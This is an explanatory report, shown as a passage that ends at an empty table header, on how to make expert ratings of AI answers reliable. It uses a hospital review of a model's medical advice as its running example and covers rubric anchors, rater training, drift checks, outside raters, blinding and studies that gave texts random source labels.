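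Some arbitrary definitions can make raters agree more, although Gara argues that such definitions would have moved the scores without bringing the models closer together. For example, if the rubric told raters to give every party founded before 1990 a negative score, raters who followed it would agree more, even though the rule has nothing to do with democracy. Gara accepts that the result cannot show whether the models moved toward the truth or only toward the rubric.

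One of the widest spreads in that study remained even when the models had the definitions. When asked whether the Syrian group Hayat Tahrir al-Sham was for or against the regime, five models gave it −9 or −10 and four gave it between +7 and +8. Their answers agreed that the group had overthrown one government and now led another, but differed on which of the two was "the regime". The average was about −2, though no model gave a score near that. A similar split among the physicians would widen the hospital's spread, and all of it would count as error.

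### Trials with human raters

The trials with human raters concern people's performance at work or in exams, not model outputs. *Behavior-Based Versus Trait-Oriented Performance Ratings* (Borman and Dunnette, 1975) came closest to isolating the effect of anchors. In that study, 23 US Navy officers rated their subordinates on scales with behavioural anchors and on scales with the same dimensions and definitions but no anchors. A third set of scales covered personal traits. The study measured leniency, halo, agreement and how well the ratings separated the subordinates, and the anchored scales did somewhat better on three of the four. But the choice of scale explained at most 5% of the variance in any measure.

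Other workplace comparisons have had mixed results, and some found no wider spread on anchored scales. These trials are also hard to combine. Saal and colleagues reviewed more than 20 articles on rating quality published from 1975 to 1977 and found that researchers measured restricted range in several ways. The most common measure, the standard deviation, also rises when raters use a scale more erratically.

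More recent studies in medical training found larger differences. *Exploring the introduction of entrustment rating scales* (Holzhausen, Maaz and colleagues, 2019) reports on a practical exam in Berlin in which 54 physicians assessed 227 medical students. The physicians filled in the usual form, which combines a checklist of clinical skills with ratings of communication from "excellent" to "poor". They also rated, on a six-point scale, how much supervision each student would need to do the same task in a real clinic. The scale ran from doing the task only together with a supervisor, at the lowest point, to working alone while someone monitored from a distance, at the highest.

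Scores on the usual form were mostly near the top, with averages between 78% and 92% across the tasks. The supervision ratings covered the whole scale, with averages between 3.3 and 4.2. About 13% of students scored below the pass mark on at least one task on the usual form, while 31% were rated below the expected level of independence on at least one task on the supervision scale.

This looks like the widening that anchors are supposed to produce, but there are two other possible explanations. The physicians knew that the supervision ratings did not count toward the students' results, so they could be frank without harming anyone. The supervision scale also measured something partly different from the usual scores. On the tasks where Holzhausen and colleagues could model the relationship, the usual scores explained between 3% and 51% of the variance in the supervision ratings. Only one physician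 scored each student on each task, so nobody can tell how much of the wider spread came from real differences between students.

In an Egyptian hospital department, examiners' scores became less spread out and agreed more closely after the department introduced descriptions of three levels of performance. Eltayar, Aref and colleagues (2022), in *Do entrustment scales make a difference in the inter-rater reliability*, studied an exam in which trainee orthopaedic surgeons discussed a case with two examiners. When the examiners relied on personal judgment, each examiner's scores had a standard deviation of about 17 percentage points, and the correlation between the two examiners' scores was 0.40. With the descriptions, the standard deviation fell to about 12 points and the correlation rose to 0.81.

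The descriptions may not fully explain the higher correlation, because the department trained its staff at the same time and the two sets of scores came from different groups of trainees. Although the two examiners agreed better on which trainees were stronger, they differed more in severity. Their average scores were 16 points apart before the change and 26 points apart after it.

*The do’s, don’ts and don’t knows of direct observation of clinical skills* describes two other studies in which descriptive scales worked better. In one, led by Crossley, assessors rated British trainees more consistently with a scale that described stages of training than with the traditional form. In the other, led by Regehr, medical teachers distinguished between trainees better with standard written portraits than with ordinary scales.

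The medical studies may have found larger effects because they changed more than the anchors. The Navy officers rated the same qualities with and without examples, while the physicians in Berlin answered a new question, one that supervisors face every day. The hospital could similarly ask how much work each answer needs before a physician would send it: none, a small edit, a substantive correction, a full rewrite, or so much that starting again would be quicker. Physicians already make this judgment when they check a colleague's draft. However, the scale would combine accuracy, clarity and completeness, so it could not replace the separate dimensions.

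### The number of points on the scale

Adding points to a scale soon brings little gain in reliability. Suppose a physician could place an answer anywhere between 1 and 5, with an output variance of 1 and an error variance of 0.49, as before. Rounding to whole numbers adds an error variance of about 1/12, or 0.08, and lowers reliability from 0.67 to 0.64. Rounding to half points lowers it only to 0.66. Going from five points to 100 would therefore raise reliability by about 0.03 at most, because the physician's own inconsistency is much larger than the rounding error.

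The calculation assumes that the answers spread over most of the scale. If nearly all of them belong between 4 and 5, rounding erases most of the differences, and finer steps near the top help more. Each extra point also needs an anchor that the experts can tell apart from the ones next to it, and few physicians could explain the difference between a 71 and a 72.

In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had 12 graduate students and six models score 150 items on scales of 0 to 5, 0 to 10 and 0 to 100. The items included summaries, conversations and potentially offensive statements. The students were not experts in the subjects they judged. The table gives intraclass correlations, which have a maximum of 1.

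| Scale | Reliability of the 12 students' average | Agreement between students' and models' averages |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 5 | 0.957 | 0.853 |
| 0 to 10 | 0.941 | 0.805 |
| 0 to 100 | 0.953 | 0.840 |

Averaging the scores of 12 people makes almost any scale look reliable. The first column corresponds to a reliability of about 0.65, 0.57 and 0.63 for a single student, so the scales differ more than they appear to. Scales with fewer points were not always better, since 0 to 100 did better than 0 to 10. On one set of open-ended conversations, the students and models agreed most on the 0-to-10 scale.

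Li and colleagues also allowed fractions on every scale, so a student could give a 3.7 out of 5. The experiment therefore tested the range of numbers, not the number of steps available to a rater. A five-point scale remains a reasonable choice for the hospital, mainly because the staff can describe each point in a sentence that a physician can apply.

### Anchoring bias

Anchoring bias occurs when a number or example seen earlier pulls a later judgment toward it. If reviewer B sees that reviewer A gave an answer a 5, B may give it a 4 instead of a 3, even though A's score contains no new information about the drug. This bias differs from the anchors on an anchored scale, which define what the scores mean.

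Santhanam and colleagues tested for this bias with 77 non-expert crowd workers. The workers rated replies from three now-obsolete chatbots for readability and coherence, using any number they liked. About half also saw a reference reply with a stated value of 100. Some workers rated both qualities on one screen, and others on separate screens.

The reference raised the average rating toward 100, from 58.92 to 72.94 on the single screen and from 61.25 to 69.02 on separate screens. Consistency between workers rose in three of the four comparisons. On separate screens, the intraclass correlation rose from 0.15 to 0.73 for coherence but fell from 0.87 to 0.84 for readability.

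The workers who saw the reference may have agreed more because the same number shifted all their scores in the same direction. But the reference also had a legitimate use, because people who may choose any number need a common unit, such as "100 is as good as this reply". The experiment cannot separate these two effects, or show whether the number or the text shifted the scores, because the workers always saw both together.

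The sample answers on an anchored scale carry the same risk, because each comes with a score. If the hospital showed its physicians only one sample, a model answer worth 5, their scores might drift upward. Samples at several points give them no single number to drift toward, though nobody in these studies tested whether that removes the bias. The staff could test for the bias by showing one group of physicians a sample worth 2 and another group a sample worth 5, then asking both to score the same new answers. If the second group gave higher scores, the samples would be influencing the scores as well as defining what each score means.

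## How are experts trained, and does training make them agree?

Even well-written anchors leave room for interpretation, so the hospital's physicians practise together before they score the real answers. Such practice has made ratings more accurate in laboratory experiments. Results among experienced clinical examiners are mixed, and some of any added agreement may come from experts adopting one another's habits.

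### A training session

The staff collect 15 sample answers that are not among the 20 in the review. Two senior physicians who will not score the real answers agree on a reference score for each sample and write a sentence explaining it. Several samples should be neither clearly good nor clearly bad. According to *The do’s, don’ts and don’t knows of direct observation of clinical skills*, assessors find it fairly easy to identify outstanding and very weak performances but struggle more with those in between.

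A, B and C read the rubric and score five of the samples alone. The staff show them the reference scores only after they finish. The table gives the scores for accuracy.

| Sample answer | Reference | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 4 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| 5 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The physicians then discuss the differences. On samples 1 to 3, B's scores are a point below everyone else's, so B has been using a stricter standard than the anchors describe.

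In Sample 4, the AI tells the patient that paracetamol tablets relieve pain within ten minutes, although they usually take longer. Expert A gave it a 4 because a careful patient would wait, while Expert C gave it a 3 because an impatient patient might take the next dose a little early. They disagreed because the anchor depends on whether the error could change what "the patient" does but doesn't specify what sort of patient. The staff therefore change the wording to "a typical patient".

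On sample 5, the three physicians agree with one another but not with the reference score. They point out that the dose in the answer is out of date, and the senior physicians correct the reference score. If nobody could challenge the reference scores, the session would have taught all three to repeat the mistake.

The physicians then take a qualifying test, in which they score the other ten samples alone and the staff require at least seven exact matches with the reference scores. Ten samples are too few to measure a physician's accuracy precisely. A physician who matches the reference 70% of the time in the long run would fail about one test in three, and one who matches it only half the time would pass about one in six. A physician who fails should therefore get more practice and a new set of samples. If the staff exclude anyone, they should report it, because removing people who disagree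 raises agreement without improving anyone's judgment.

*Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues, 2026) describes a different test, which the evaluation company Forum AI uses to select its expert panels. Candidates work through pre-scored and ambiguous cases, and the company assesses how thorough and disciplined their reasoning is, not whether their answers match. This keeps capable dissenters on the panel, but someone still has to judge the reasoning.

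After the test, the physicians score the real answers without talking to one another. *When Empathy Misses the Goal* (Ariel and Laban, 2026) adds useful rules for this stage. Its raters work in batches of at most 20, score the dimensions in a fixed order without going back, and give a written reason for every score at either end of the scale. If the hospital's staff clarify an anchor after this scoring has begun, the physicians should rescore the answers they have already finished.

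### Teaching a standard or warning about errors

Personnel psychologists call the core of this session frame-of-reference training, which Bernardin and Buckley proposed in 1981 for people who rate employees. Trainees learn what each dimension covers, rate sample performances, and hear why experts would have given a particular score, so that everyone judges by the same standard.

Rater error training, an older method, teaches people to recognise and avoid halo, leniency and other rating errors. But a rater can avoid the score patterns these errors produce without judging any better. For example, a rater who has just learned about halo might read an answer that deserves a 5 on all three dimensions and give it a 5, a 4 and a 3 so that the scores don't look suspiciously alike. The halo effect then appears smaller, but two of the scores are wrong.

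Borman (1979), in *Format and Training Effects on Rating Accuracy and Rater Errors*, also found that training reduced halo in ratings of videotaped workers but did not improve accuracy. The reduction in halo differed between the two jobs.

*Does effectiveness in performance appraisal improve with rater training?* (Rosales Sánchez, Díaz-Cabrera and Hernández-Fernaud, 2019) compared methods of training raters. In the study, 85 psychology students watched a video of an office worker and rated the work on a nine-point scale. Three experts had agreed on a reference rating. Training on rating errors raised students' scores on a quiz about rating biases from 2.7 to 7.7 out of 10, but their ratings of the worker remained 0.7 to 0.8 points from the experts' rating. Among students who learned about the rating dimensions and practised with a frame of reference, the average gap fell from 0.6 points before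 training to 0.4 afterwards and 0.2 a month later.

The researchers repeated the experiment with 42 employees, most of them managers or professionals. A programme that combined frame-of-reference training with error training and practice in observation reduced the gap from 0.7 to 0.4 points, and to 0.2 after a month. Only the employees in this programme gave ratings significantly closer to the experts' than untrained employees did. The groups in both experiments had only 13 to 19 people each, and the researchers assigned employees to groups according to when they were available.

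Two meta-analyses, which pool the results of many experiments, estimate the effect of frame-of-reference training as *d*, the difference between the average accuracy of trained and untrained raters, measured in standard deviations. Woehr and Huffcutt (1994), in *Rater training for performance appraisal*, found an effect of 0.83. Roch, Woehr and colleagues (2012), in *Rater training revisited*, included more than four times as many studies and found 0.50. If accuracy follows a bell curve, 0.83 means that the average trained rater is more accurate than about 80% of untrained raters, and 0.50 means about 69%. The smaller estimate is probably the better guide because it draws on more evidence.

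The size of the gain also depends on how researchers define accuracy. Roch and colleagues found one of the largest gains on Borman's differential accuracy, which is based on the correlation between a rater's scores and the reference scores. A correlation would not detect that a rater, like B, is consistently severe.

### Training experienced examiners

A physician with 20 years of practice has a long-held standard to give up, unlike a student rater. The hospital's review is therefore closer to clinical examinations, in which physicians watch and score medical students as they examine or talk to patients.

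*Examiner training and calibration for simulated clinical examinations* (Thampy, Callanan and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 20 studies. Nearly all the studies of calibration used frame-of-reference methods, and the results were inconsistent. In the largest trial, with 171 examiners at 12 medical schools, one group spent 35 minutes watching two sample performances, seeing benchmark scores with explanations, and discussing them. The training did not make the examiners' scores more accurate overall, but it did make them more accurate for a borderline performance. It also reduced the variation among examiners whose scores were unusually far from the rest.

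The hospital has good reason to put borderline answers in its training set. Physicians need little help to see that recommending daily ibuprofen with warfarin is dangerous. Training is more likely to help them score an answer that gives the right advice but mentions the warning signs only vaguely.

In several studies, training also made examiners more severe. In one trial, physicians had a 90-minute training session four days before they scored videos of 242 students. They were no more accurate than untrained physicians, but they gave lower scores. After a three-day programme in Tanzania, raters often gave average scores to performances that the actors had meant to be excellent. Lower scores can be an improvement if untrained examiners are too lenient, but some of the studies had no reference scores to check this against. The practical lesson for the hospital is to train every physician,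 so that training does not make some more severe than others.

Training does not reliably remove differences in severity between examiners. In the Egyptian surgical exam, the gap between the two examiners' average scores grew even though the department had trained its staff. Thampy and colleagues cite other work in which groups of examiners continued to differ despite efforts to standardise them. Some researchers therefore estimate each examiner's severity and adjust the scores instead of trying to change the examiner.

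It is also unclear how long the benefits last. Watari, Ohtsuka and colleagues (2023), in *Effects of online frame-of-reference training on assessment accuracy*, randomly assigned 36 physical therapists to two 90-minute online sessions or to studying the rubric alone. The trained group's scores agreed better with the correct scores after the sessions and still did a month later. According to Thampy and colleagues, therapists who were already accurate gained nothing. In a 1980 study, 18 examiners rescored the same videos two months after up to two and a half hours of training and agreed no better than before.

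These two results do not show that the effect fades in the second month, because the 1980 study did not test the examiners straight after the training. Thampy and colleagues found no consistent relationship between when training took place and its effect, and they found no studies of refresher sessions. Training the physicians a day or two before they score is sensible, but the staff can't assume that it has worked or that it will last.

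Longer training does not reliably help. Vergis, Leung and Robertson (2020), in *Rater Training in Medical Education*, describe a trial that randomly assigned 44 surgeons to a short or a longer version of frame-of-reference training. Accuracy was 80% with the short version and 88% with the longer one, a difference that could be due to chance. The content of training may matter more than its length. Thampy and colleagues argue that discussion was an important part of the programmes that worked, since examiners who only watch examples may never find out why their scores differ.

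### Checking for drift

Drift is a minor problem if the physicians score 20 answers in one afternoon. But suppose the hospital extends the review to 400 answers over four weeks. If B's average rises from 3.1 in the first week to 3.4 in the last, B may have become more lenient, or the later answers may be better.

The staff can separate these explanations by putting some of the first week's answers back into the last week's batch, in a new position and without marking them as repeats. The answers have not changed, so any consistent difference in their scores must come from B.

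The number of repeats matters because nobody scores the same answer identically every time. Suppose the differences between B's first and second scores have a standard deviation of 0.7 even when B's standard has not changed. The uncertainty in the average difference, called its standard error, is then:

standard error = 0.7 / √(number of repeated answers)

With five repeats, the standard error is 0.31, so a rise of 0.3 could easily be chance. With 20 repeats, the standard error falls to 0.16, and the same rise is almost twice that. This is reason enough to ask B to review the anchors and sample answers, even though the rise could still be chance.

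The staff can also mix in answers that already have reference scores, at regular intervals. These show whether B is moving toward the intended standard or away from it. They are most useful when all three physicians drift together. If all three become half a point more lenient, they still agree as closely as before, and the change is visible only when their scores are compared with the reference scores or their own earlier scores. The pre-scored answers must look like all the others, or the physicians may take special care with them.

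*Determining influence, interaction and causality of contrast and sequence effects* describes a similar design in a clinical exam. Examiners scored videos of student performances between live candidates. Half of the examiners saw videos A and B early and C and D late, and the other half saw them in the opposite order. The researchers could then measure the effect of timing by comparing early and late scores for the same performance.

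If the staff find drift, they can ask the physician to rescore everything since the last satisfactory check. They can also put equal numbers of the model's and the colleagues' answers in every batch from the start, so that any drift affects both averages about equally.

### Scorers who did not write the rubric

High agreement among the hospital's physicians might depend on decisions they made in conversation and never wrote down. To find out, the staff could give the rubric and the training materials to two physicians at another hospital and ask them to score some of the same answers. If the two outside physicians agree with each other but not with A, B and C, the original panel probably shares a habit that isn't in the rubric. If the two disagree with each other, the rubric may be unclear.

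Goldfarb and colleagues tested written standards for the sources that AI models cite in answers about the news. Senior experts helped develop the standards. Two other experts then sorted sources into six types, such as scholarly or journalistic, and marked whether a government controlled the outlet, without seeing each other's labels.

The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. They used a validation set of about 230 sources, which they also used to adjust an automated grader, and a separate test set of about 150 sources. Alpha for the type of source was 0.82 in the validation set and 0.83 in the test set. Alpha for state control was 0.93 in the validation set but only 0.69 in the test set.

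The lower figure may reflect how rare state-controlled outlets were in the test set, rather than experts applying the standard less carefully. Alpha is very sensitive to a few disagreements about a rare label. If two experts flag the same ten sources out of 150 and disagree about three others, alpha is 0.86. Three more disagreements lower it to 0.75, although the experts still agree on 96% of the sources.

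Goldfarb and colleagues set a minimum agreement of 0.67. When agreement falls below that, senior experts look for ambiguities in the standards. The standard for state control passed, but its 95% confidence interval ran from 0.52 to 0.83, so the true agreement could be well below the minimum. A third standard, on whether an answer was politically neutral, reached 0.72 in its test set. Agreement on which way the non-neutral answers leaned was 0.65, just below the minimum. The standard for source type clearly worked for people who had not written it, but the evidence for the other standards is weaker.

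Ariel and Laban tested their rubric on lay people. Their benchmark measures how often a model comforts users instead of helping them, for example by reassuring someone who has lost a job without mentioning unemployment benefits. Ariel and Laban scored all 4,134 responses from 18 models without knowing which model wrote each one. Two people recruited through Prolific, an online platform for study participants, were then given the anchors, worked examples and a comprehension check, and scored 191 of the responses.

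| Dimension | Weighted kappa between the two outsiders | Weighted kappa between the outsiders' average and the authors |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the response advances the user's goal | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Whether it deals with obstacles to the goal | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| How far comfort replaces help | 0.79 | 0.82 |

These figures are more informative than the agreement between the authors, who acknowledge that two people who developed a rubric together will agree "almost by construction". The outsiders' scores also put the models in nearly the same order as the authors' did, with a correlation of 0.94 across the nine models that had enough relevant responses.

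The rubric may have transferred well because it gives raters a specific task. To score the third dimension, they imagine deleting every purely supportive sentence and judge whether the rest is still a useful answer. The scoring manual also states the user's goal and any facts that stand in its way, so a rater doesn't need to know, for instance, an eligibility rule that the model overlooked. The hospital's accuracy scale, by contrast, depends on the rater's own medical knowledge. Lay people might apply it consistently and still miss a wrong dose, so the hospital's outside raters would have to be physicians too.

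### Agreement by convention

In the hospital's review, physician A scored answer 7 as a 4, B as a 3 and C as a 5. Suppose they meet afterwards and all settle on a 4. They now agree perfectly, but the average is still 4, and they may not have learned anything about the answer. B and C may have changed their scores because A runs the department, because 4 was the obvious compromise, or because A gave a good reason.

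Training can also raise agreement without making the scores more accurate. Ariel and Laban's manual tells raters who hesitate between two neighbouring scores to choose the lower one. Raters who follow this rule will agree more often, even though the lower score isn't necessarily right. Such a convention does little harm if it is in the rubric, where outsiders can follow it and readers can take it into account. It is harder to detect if the physicians remember it from a meeting but nobody wrote it down.

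Some differences between experts may also be worth keeping. *Understanding contexts and mechanisms through which video based benchmarking promotes alignment* (Edwards, Yeates and colleagues, 2025) contrasts the view that disagreement between assessors is error with the view that it is a legitimate difference of opinion. Exam researchers mostly take the first view because an exam has to compare candidates on equal terms. Thampy and colleagues warn that examiners who become more severe after training may be moving closer to the standard or suppressing sound professional judgment.

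The simplest protection is to have experts score before they discuss, and to keep those first scores. The staff should calculate agreement from the original 4, 3 and 5, even if they later use the agreed 4 for another purpose. In Goldfarb and colleagues' study, two experts labelled the sources independently, and a senior expert then settled their disagreements.

Adding written reasons to reference scores can make physicians less likely to defer to them, because a reason is easier to challenge than a number. Edwards and colleagues interviewed 16 examiners who had seen benchmark scores and explanations either before or after watching a sample performance. Some adjusted their standards and others rejected the benchmark, particularly when the explanation did not convince them. Examiners who knew the score beforehand engaged less with the performance. The hospital's physicians should therefore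 commit to a score before seeing the reference score and its explanation.

These measures can't remove a convention that the physicians picked up in training, because their first scores on the real answers already reflect it. The outside physicians offer a better check, provided they learn the standard from the written materials and not from the same trainer. Even then, the reference scores come from a particular group of experts, and Goldfarb and colleagues accept that another equally qualified panel might have produced different labels.

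When experts still disagree for good reasons, Goldfarb and colleagues ask a larger group and, if necessary, take a majority vote. They acknowledge that a single label hides the ambiguity in these cases, and they plan to mark such cases in future. The hospital could mark them from the start by recording each expert's score and reasons whenever a disagreement remains.

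## Does hiding the source work?

Even physicians who share a standard may score an answer differently if they think a machine wrote it. Blinding should prevent this, but in some reviews the experts have recognised nearly every model answer, while in others they have done no better than chance. Recognising the source doesn't necessarily change the score. The best evidence on whether it does comes from experiments that assign source labels to texts at random.

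### What to hide, and what gives the source away

The hospital's staff can hide the obvious signs of an answer's source in an hour. They remove names and self-references, then copy each answer into a new file, because the original file's properties may list its author and the model's ten files may all date from the same minute. They also shuffle the order of the answers separately for each question. If the model's answer always came first, a physician who recognised one of its answers would know the source of all ten.

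The remaining clues are in the writing. In *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, the comparison of drug advice, researchers removed sentences in which the chatbot called itself an AI and labelled the two answers to each query A and B in random order. One of the three evaluators still identified 69 of the 70 chatbot answers, and the other two identified all 70. Length may have been one clue, since the chatbot's answers had a median of 186 words and the physicians' 77. The evaluators also saw both answers together, so they only had to pick the more machine-like of the two.

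Tone and structure also differ. *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) “Empathy”?* (Ruben, Blanch-Hartigan and Hall, 2025) compared ChatGPT's and physicians' answers to 65 questions from an online forum. Research assistants who did not know the source coded the answers on a three-point scale. The chatbot's answers were more structured (2.04 against 1.29) and did more to acknowledge the patient's feelings (1.81 against 1.19). The physicians' answers seemed far more hurried (2.42 against 1.11).

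Most people are nevertheless bad at spotting AI text. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (Ramos, 2026) reviewed 30 studies of whether people can tell AI content from human content. Only two of the 24 results for text were clearly above chance. Subject experts often did poorly too. For example, 20 oral and maxillofacial surgeons correctly identified the authorship of research manuscripts 54% of the time.

However, Ramos calculated the uncertainty from the number of raters, not the number of judgments. By that method, the result for a panel of three or fewer can never be clearly above chance, even with perfect accuracy. Two people who assess applicants to a physical therapy programme identified AI-written personal statements with 97% and 99% accuracy, yet the review does not count their result as clearly above chance. The review therefore provides little evidence about small expert panels like the hospital's.

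Experience with AI may matter more than knowledge of the subject. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) cites research in which training raised people's accuracy only to about 55%, while people who wrote with language models every day recognised AI-written non-fiction with high accuracy. Expectations may matter too. In one study in Ramos's review, people who knew that their conversation partner might be a chatbot identified it correctly 85% of the time, compared with 52% for people who weren't warned. Physicians who know they are reviewing AI answers will probably look for signs of AI writing.

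### Telling one model from another

If the hospital compares two models, an orderly, unhurried tone may not help the physicians tell them apart, because both models may have it. They would need to know each model's habits, such as how it usually opens an answer or how often it uses bold type. Researchers seem to have studied whether people can tell models apart less than whether they can tell AI writing from human writing, although GDPval acknowledges that experts could identify a model by its style.

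A general dislike of AI lowers both models' scores and may leave the difference between them unchanged, but a preference for one company's model changes that difference. A physician can be biased even without knowing which model is which. If five answers open with the same cheerful sentence, physician C may realise that they came from the same model and let a dangerous mistake in one lower the scores of the other four.

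Asking C to name the model would not reveal this. After the scoring, the staff could instead show C pairs of answers and ask whether the same model wrote both. Removing stock openings and closings from every answer before the scoring would make the models harder to recognise.

### Clinicians who recognised the source

Guo, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Model Counseling for Continuous Glucose Monitoring in Diabetes*, checked their blinding unusually thoroughly. They built 12 cases from anonymised readings from glucose monitors (wearable blood-sugar sensors) and invented a patient for each. Six senior UK diabetes clinicians each answered 12 questions on each of two cases, as if writing to the patient. GPT-5.1 answered the same 144 questions using passages retrieved from guidelines and patient education materials.

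The same six clinicians then scored the 288 answers on six dimensions, from 1 (very poor) to 5 (excellent). Three of them scored each answer, for 864 ratings in total, and nobody scored their own answers. With each rating, they also guessed whether a clinician or a model had written the answer, or chose "not sure".

The six raters named the source correctly in 80.7% of the ratings, or 87.5% when the 67 "not sure" responses are excluded. Five of them were right in 82% to 100% of their definite guesses, and the sixth in exactly half. The preprint was titled *Blinded Multi-Rater Comparative Evaluation of a Large Language Model and Clinician-Authored Responses*, but the published title uses "source-masked", and Guo and colleagues describe the study as "imperfectly blinded in practice".

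The AI answers scored higher on every dimension. The table also gives the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), which estimates reliability, for one clinician's scores and for the average of three.

| Dimension | AI answers | Clinicians' answers | ICC, one clinician | ICC, average of three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical accuracy | 4.40 | 3.84 | 0.09 | 0.22 |
| Guideline adherence | 4.31 | 3.82 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
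| Clarity | 4.44 | 3.73 | 0.21 | 0.45 |
| Personalisation | 4.25 | 3.38 | 0.22 | 0.46 |
| Actionability | 4.42 | 3.43 | 0.32 | 0.59 |
| Empathy | 4.37 | 3.30 | 0.32 | 0.59 |
| Average of all six | 4.37 | 3.58 | 0.27 | 0.53 |

Reliability was low, and highest on the dimensions where the two sources differed most. When Guo and colleagues calculated the ICC of the overall score separately for each source, the reliability of a single clinician's score was 0.15 for the AI answers and 0.05 for the clinicians' answers. Some drop is normal, because answers from one source vary less than answers from both. Even so, the clinicians seem to have agreed mainly that the AI answers were better, and hardly at all on which of their colleagues' answers were better. Since they usually recognised the source, their preference for the AI answers could reflect the quality of the answers, a shared opinion of AI,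 or both.

Length was an obvious clue to the source. Guo and colleagues had suggested that the clinicians write 150 to 250 words, but the clinicians' answers averaged 73 words and the AI answers 211. When the researchers added word count to their statistical model, they found no significant relationship between length and overall quality and concluded that length did not explain the gap in scores. For empathy, though, an extra 100 words in a clinician's answer was associated with a score about 0.24 points lower.

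This adjustment is weaker than it sounds, because it needs human and AI answers of similar length to compare. One clinician averaged 191 words, so the other five averaged only about 49. The comparison at equal length therefore depends heavily on that clinician's writing. The adjustment also covers only length, but an answer's tone or structure can reveal its source too.

The raters' earlier experience may also have affected the scores. They had just written answers to similar questions, so they knew how a busy colleague might reply and may have judged the answers against their own. One had also reviewed draft AI answers while the researchers were developing the system. It is hard to say which source these experiences would favour.

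Safety scores differed much less between the sources than quality scores did. The clinicians flagged a safety concern in about 10% of the ratings for each source, and a major one in 0.7%. If they had simply favoured whatever they recognised as AI, they might also have flagged it less often, but such flags were too rare to rule out a modest bias.

Experts who recognise the source do not always prefer the AI. In *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, all three evaluators gave the physicians' answers a median of 5 for quality of information and the chatbot's answers a median of 2. That study used the much older GPT-3.5 on difficult questions from health professionals, so the physicians' answers may really have been better. The evaluators were also among the paper's authors, and a bias against AI could have widened the gap.

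### Clinicians who guessed at chance

Blinding worked much better in a Swedish study, *Artificial intelligence vs. human expert* (Franke Föyen, Zapel and colleagues, 2025). The researchers took six readers' questions and the published expert answers from a newspaper's mental health column. A chatbot based on GPT-4 answered the same questions after receiving 20 other columns as examples and instructions to imitate their style. The researchers then removed bullet points and other typical signs of AI writing from its answers.

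Forty-three mental health clinicians (40 psychologists and three psychotherapists) each read at least two questions with both answers, rated the answers from 1 to 5 on scientific quality and three kinds of empathy, and guessed who had written each one. They guessed correctly 45% of the time, which is consistent with chance.

One likely reason is that the human answers were polished and long, with a median of 834 words across the columns used in the project. In the diabetes study, by contrast, the short length of the clinicians' replies may have revealed their source as much as anything in the model's replies did. One columnist wrote 67% of the expert answers in the Swedish test, so the result depends partly on how easy that person's style is to imitate.

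Answers actually written by AI scored 3.46 for scientific quality and those written by experts scored 3.21, a difference that could be due to chance. The AI answers scored significantly higher on two of the three kinds of empathy. The study may have missed smaller differences because the researchers ran short of time and money and stopped well below the 64 participants they had planned.

The differences were much larger when the answers were grouped by believed author. Answers that the clinicians attributed to an expert averaged 3.75 for scientific quality, and those they attributed to AI averaged 2.93. For emotional empathy, the averages were 4.12 and 2.42. When the clinicians chose between the two answers, they preferred the one they believed came from an expert about 94% of the time. Franke Föyen and colleagues interpret this as a bias in favour of experts.

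But the same numbers could appear without bias. Suppose 100 clinicians each read two answers, one from an expert and one from a model, and the two sources are equally good on average. Each clinician gives a 4 to the answer they prefer and a 3 to the other. They cannot tell who wrote either answer, but they assume that experts give better advice, so they all guess that the expert wrote the answer they scored 4.

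Suppose clinicians score answers without knowing the source, then guess that experts wrote the answers they liked, which average 4, and that AI wrote the others, which average 3. About half of their guesses will be right. Every clinician will have given the supposed experts higher scores, but no score will have changed because of the source, since the clinicians scored the answers before guessing who wrote them.

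The Swedish clinicians may have done this, or they may have noticed an odd phrase, decided that a machine wrote the answer and scored it lower. Both could also have happened. Researchers cannot tell from one person's guesses and scores which came first, so they need to control what the readers believe.

### What random labels show

In a random-label experiment, researchers randomly label a text as human or AI for each reader. The text is the same either way, so any difference in average scores beyond chance must come from the label.

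Harasta, Novotná and Savelka (2024), in *It Cannot Be Right If It Was Written by AI*, tested 33 lawyers and 42 law students. Each participant scored two acknowledgements of debt, both written by people but one labelled as AI-written and the other as human-written. The researchers swapped the labels for half of the group. For correctness, 35 participants scored the human-labelled document higher, seven scored the AI-labelled one higher, and 33 scored them equally. Seeing both labels may have encouraged participants to look for a difference.

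In *Out with AI, in with the psychiatrist*, psychiatrists rated summaries and recommendations for treating depression that were labeled as coming from another psychiatrist or from an AI. The AI label lowered the average rating of summaries by 0.41 points, and errors lowered it by 0.65. For recommendations, the label mattered much less than errors (0.29 points against 1.57).

Greater expertise does not reliably reduce the label's influence on ratings. In *Do as AI say*, radiologists rated advice about chest X-rays lower when it carried an AI label, although human experts had written all of it. Physicians with less expertise in reading X-rays did not. A follow-up, *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, also found that the label barely changed such physicians' ratings. The law students, however, seemed more influenced than the lawyers,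 but that difference could be due to chance.

Larger experiments have used lay people. Ruben and colleagues told 1,454 participants that an answer to a patient's question came from either a physician or a chatbot, regardless of who had written it. In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, lay readers found medical advice less empathetic and less reliable when it was labelled as AI, but just as easy to understand. Advice labelled as written jointly by a human and an AI was rated no better than advice labelled as AI alone.

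Festor, Snels and Kleinberg (2026), in *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems*, reported no significant effect of the source label when 641 lay people rated relationship advice. In a second experiment with 500 people, they repeated the label on every page, and the AI label significantly lowered two of the four ratings, including overall quality. They used a strict significance threshold (p < 0.01). At the more common threshold of 0.05, the effect would have been significant for overall quality in the first experiment and for all four ratings in the second, so the evidence that an AI label lowers ratings is stronger than they concluded.

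Todasco and Cesare (2026), in *Know Your Author*, found no reliable penalty for labelling fiction as AI-written. Their 254 lay readers each read one of two very short stories, both by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was attributed to a human author, to Claude or to no one. Readers typically estimated that the human author had spent 148 minutes on the story and Claude six, but they did not rate the story reliably higher when it was attributed to a human. The experiment was too small to rule out a small penalty.

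| Study | Raters | What they scored | Human label | AI label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
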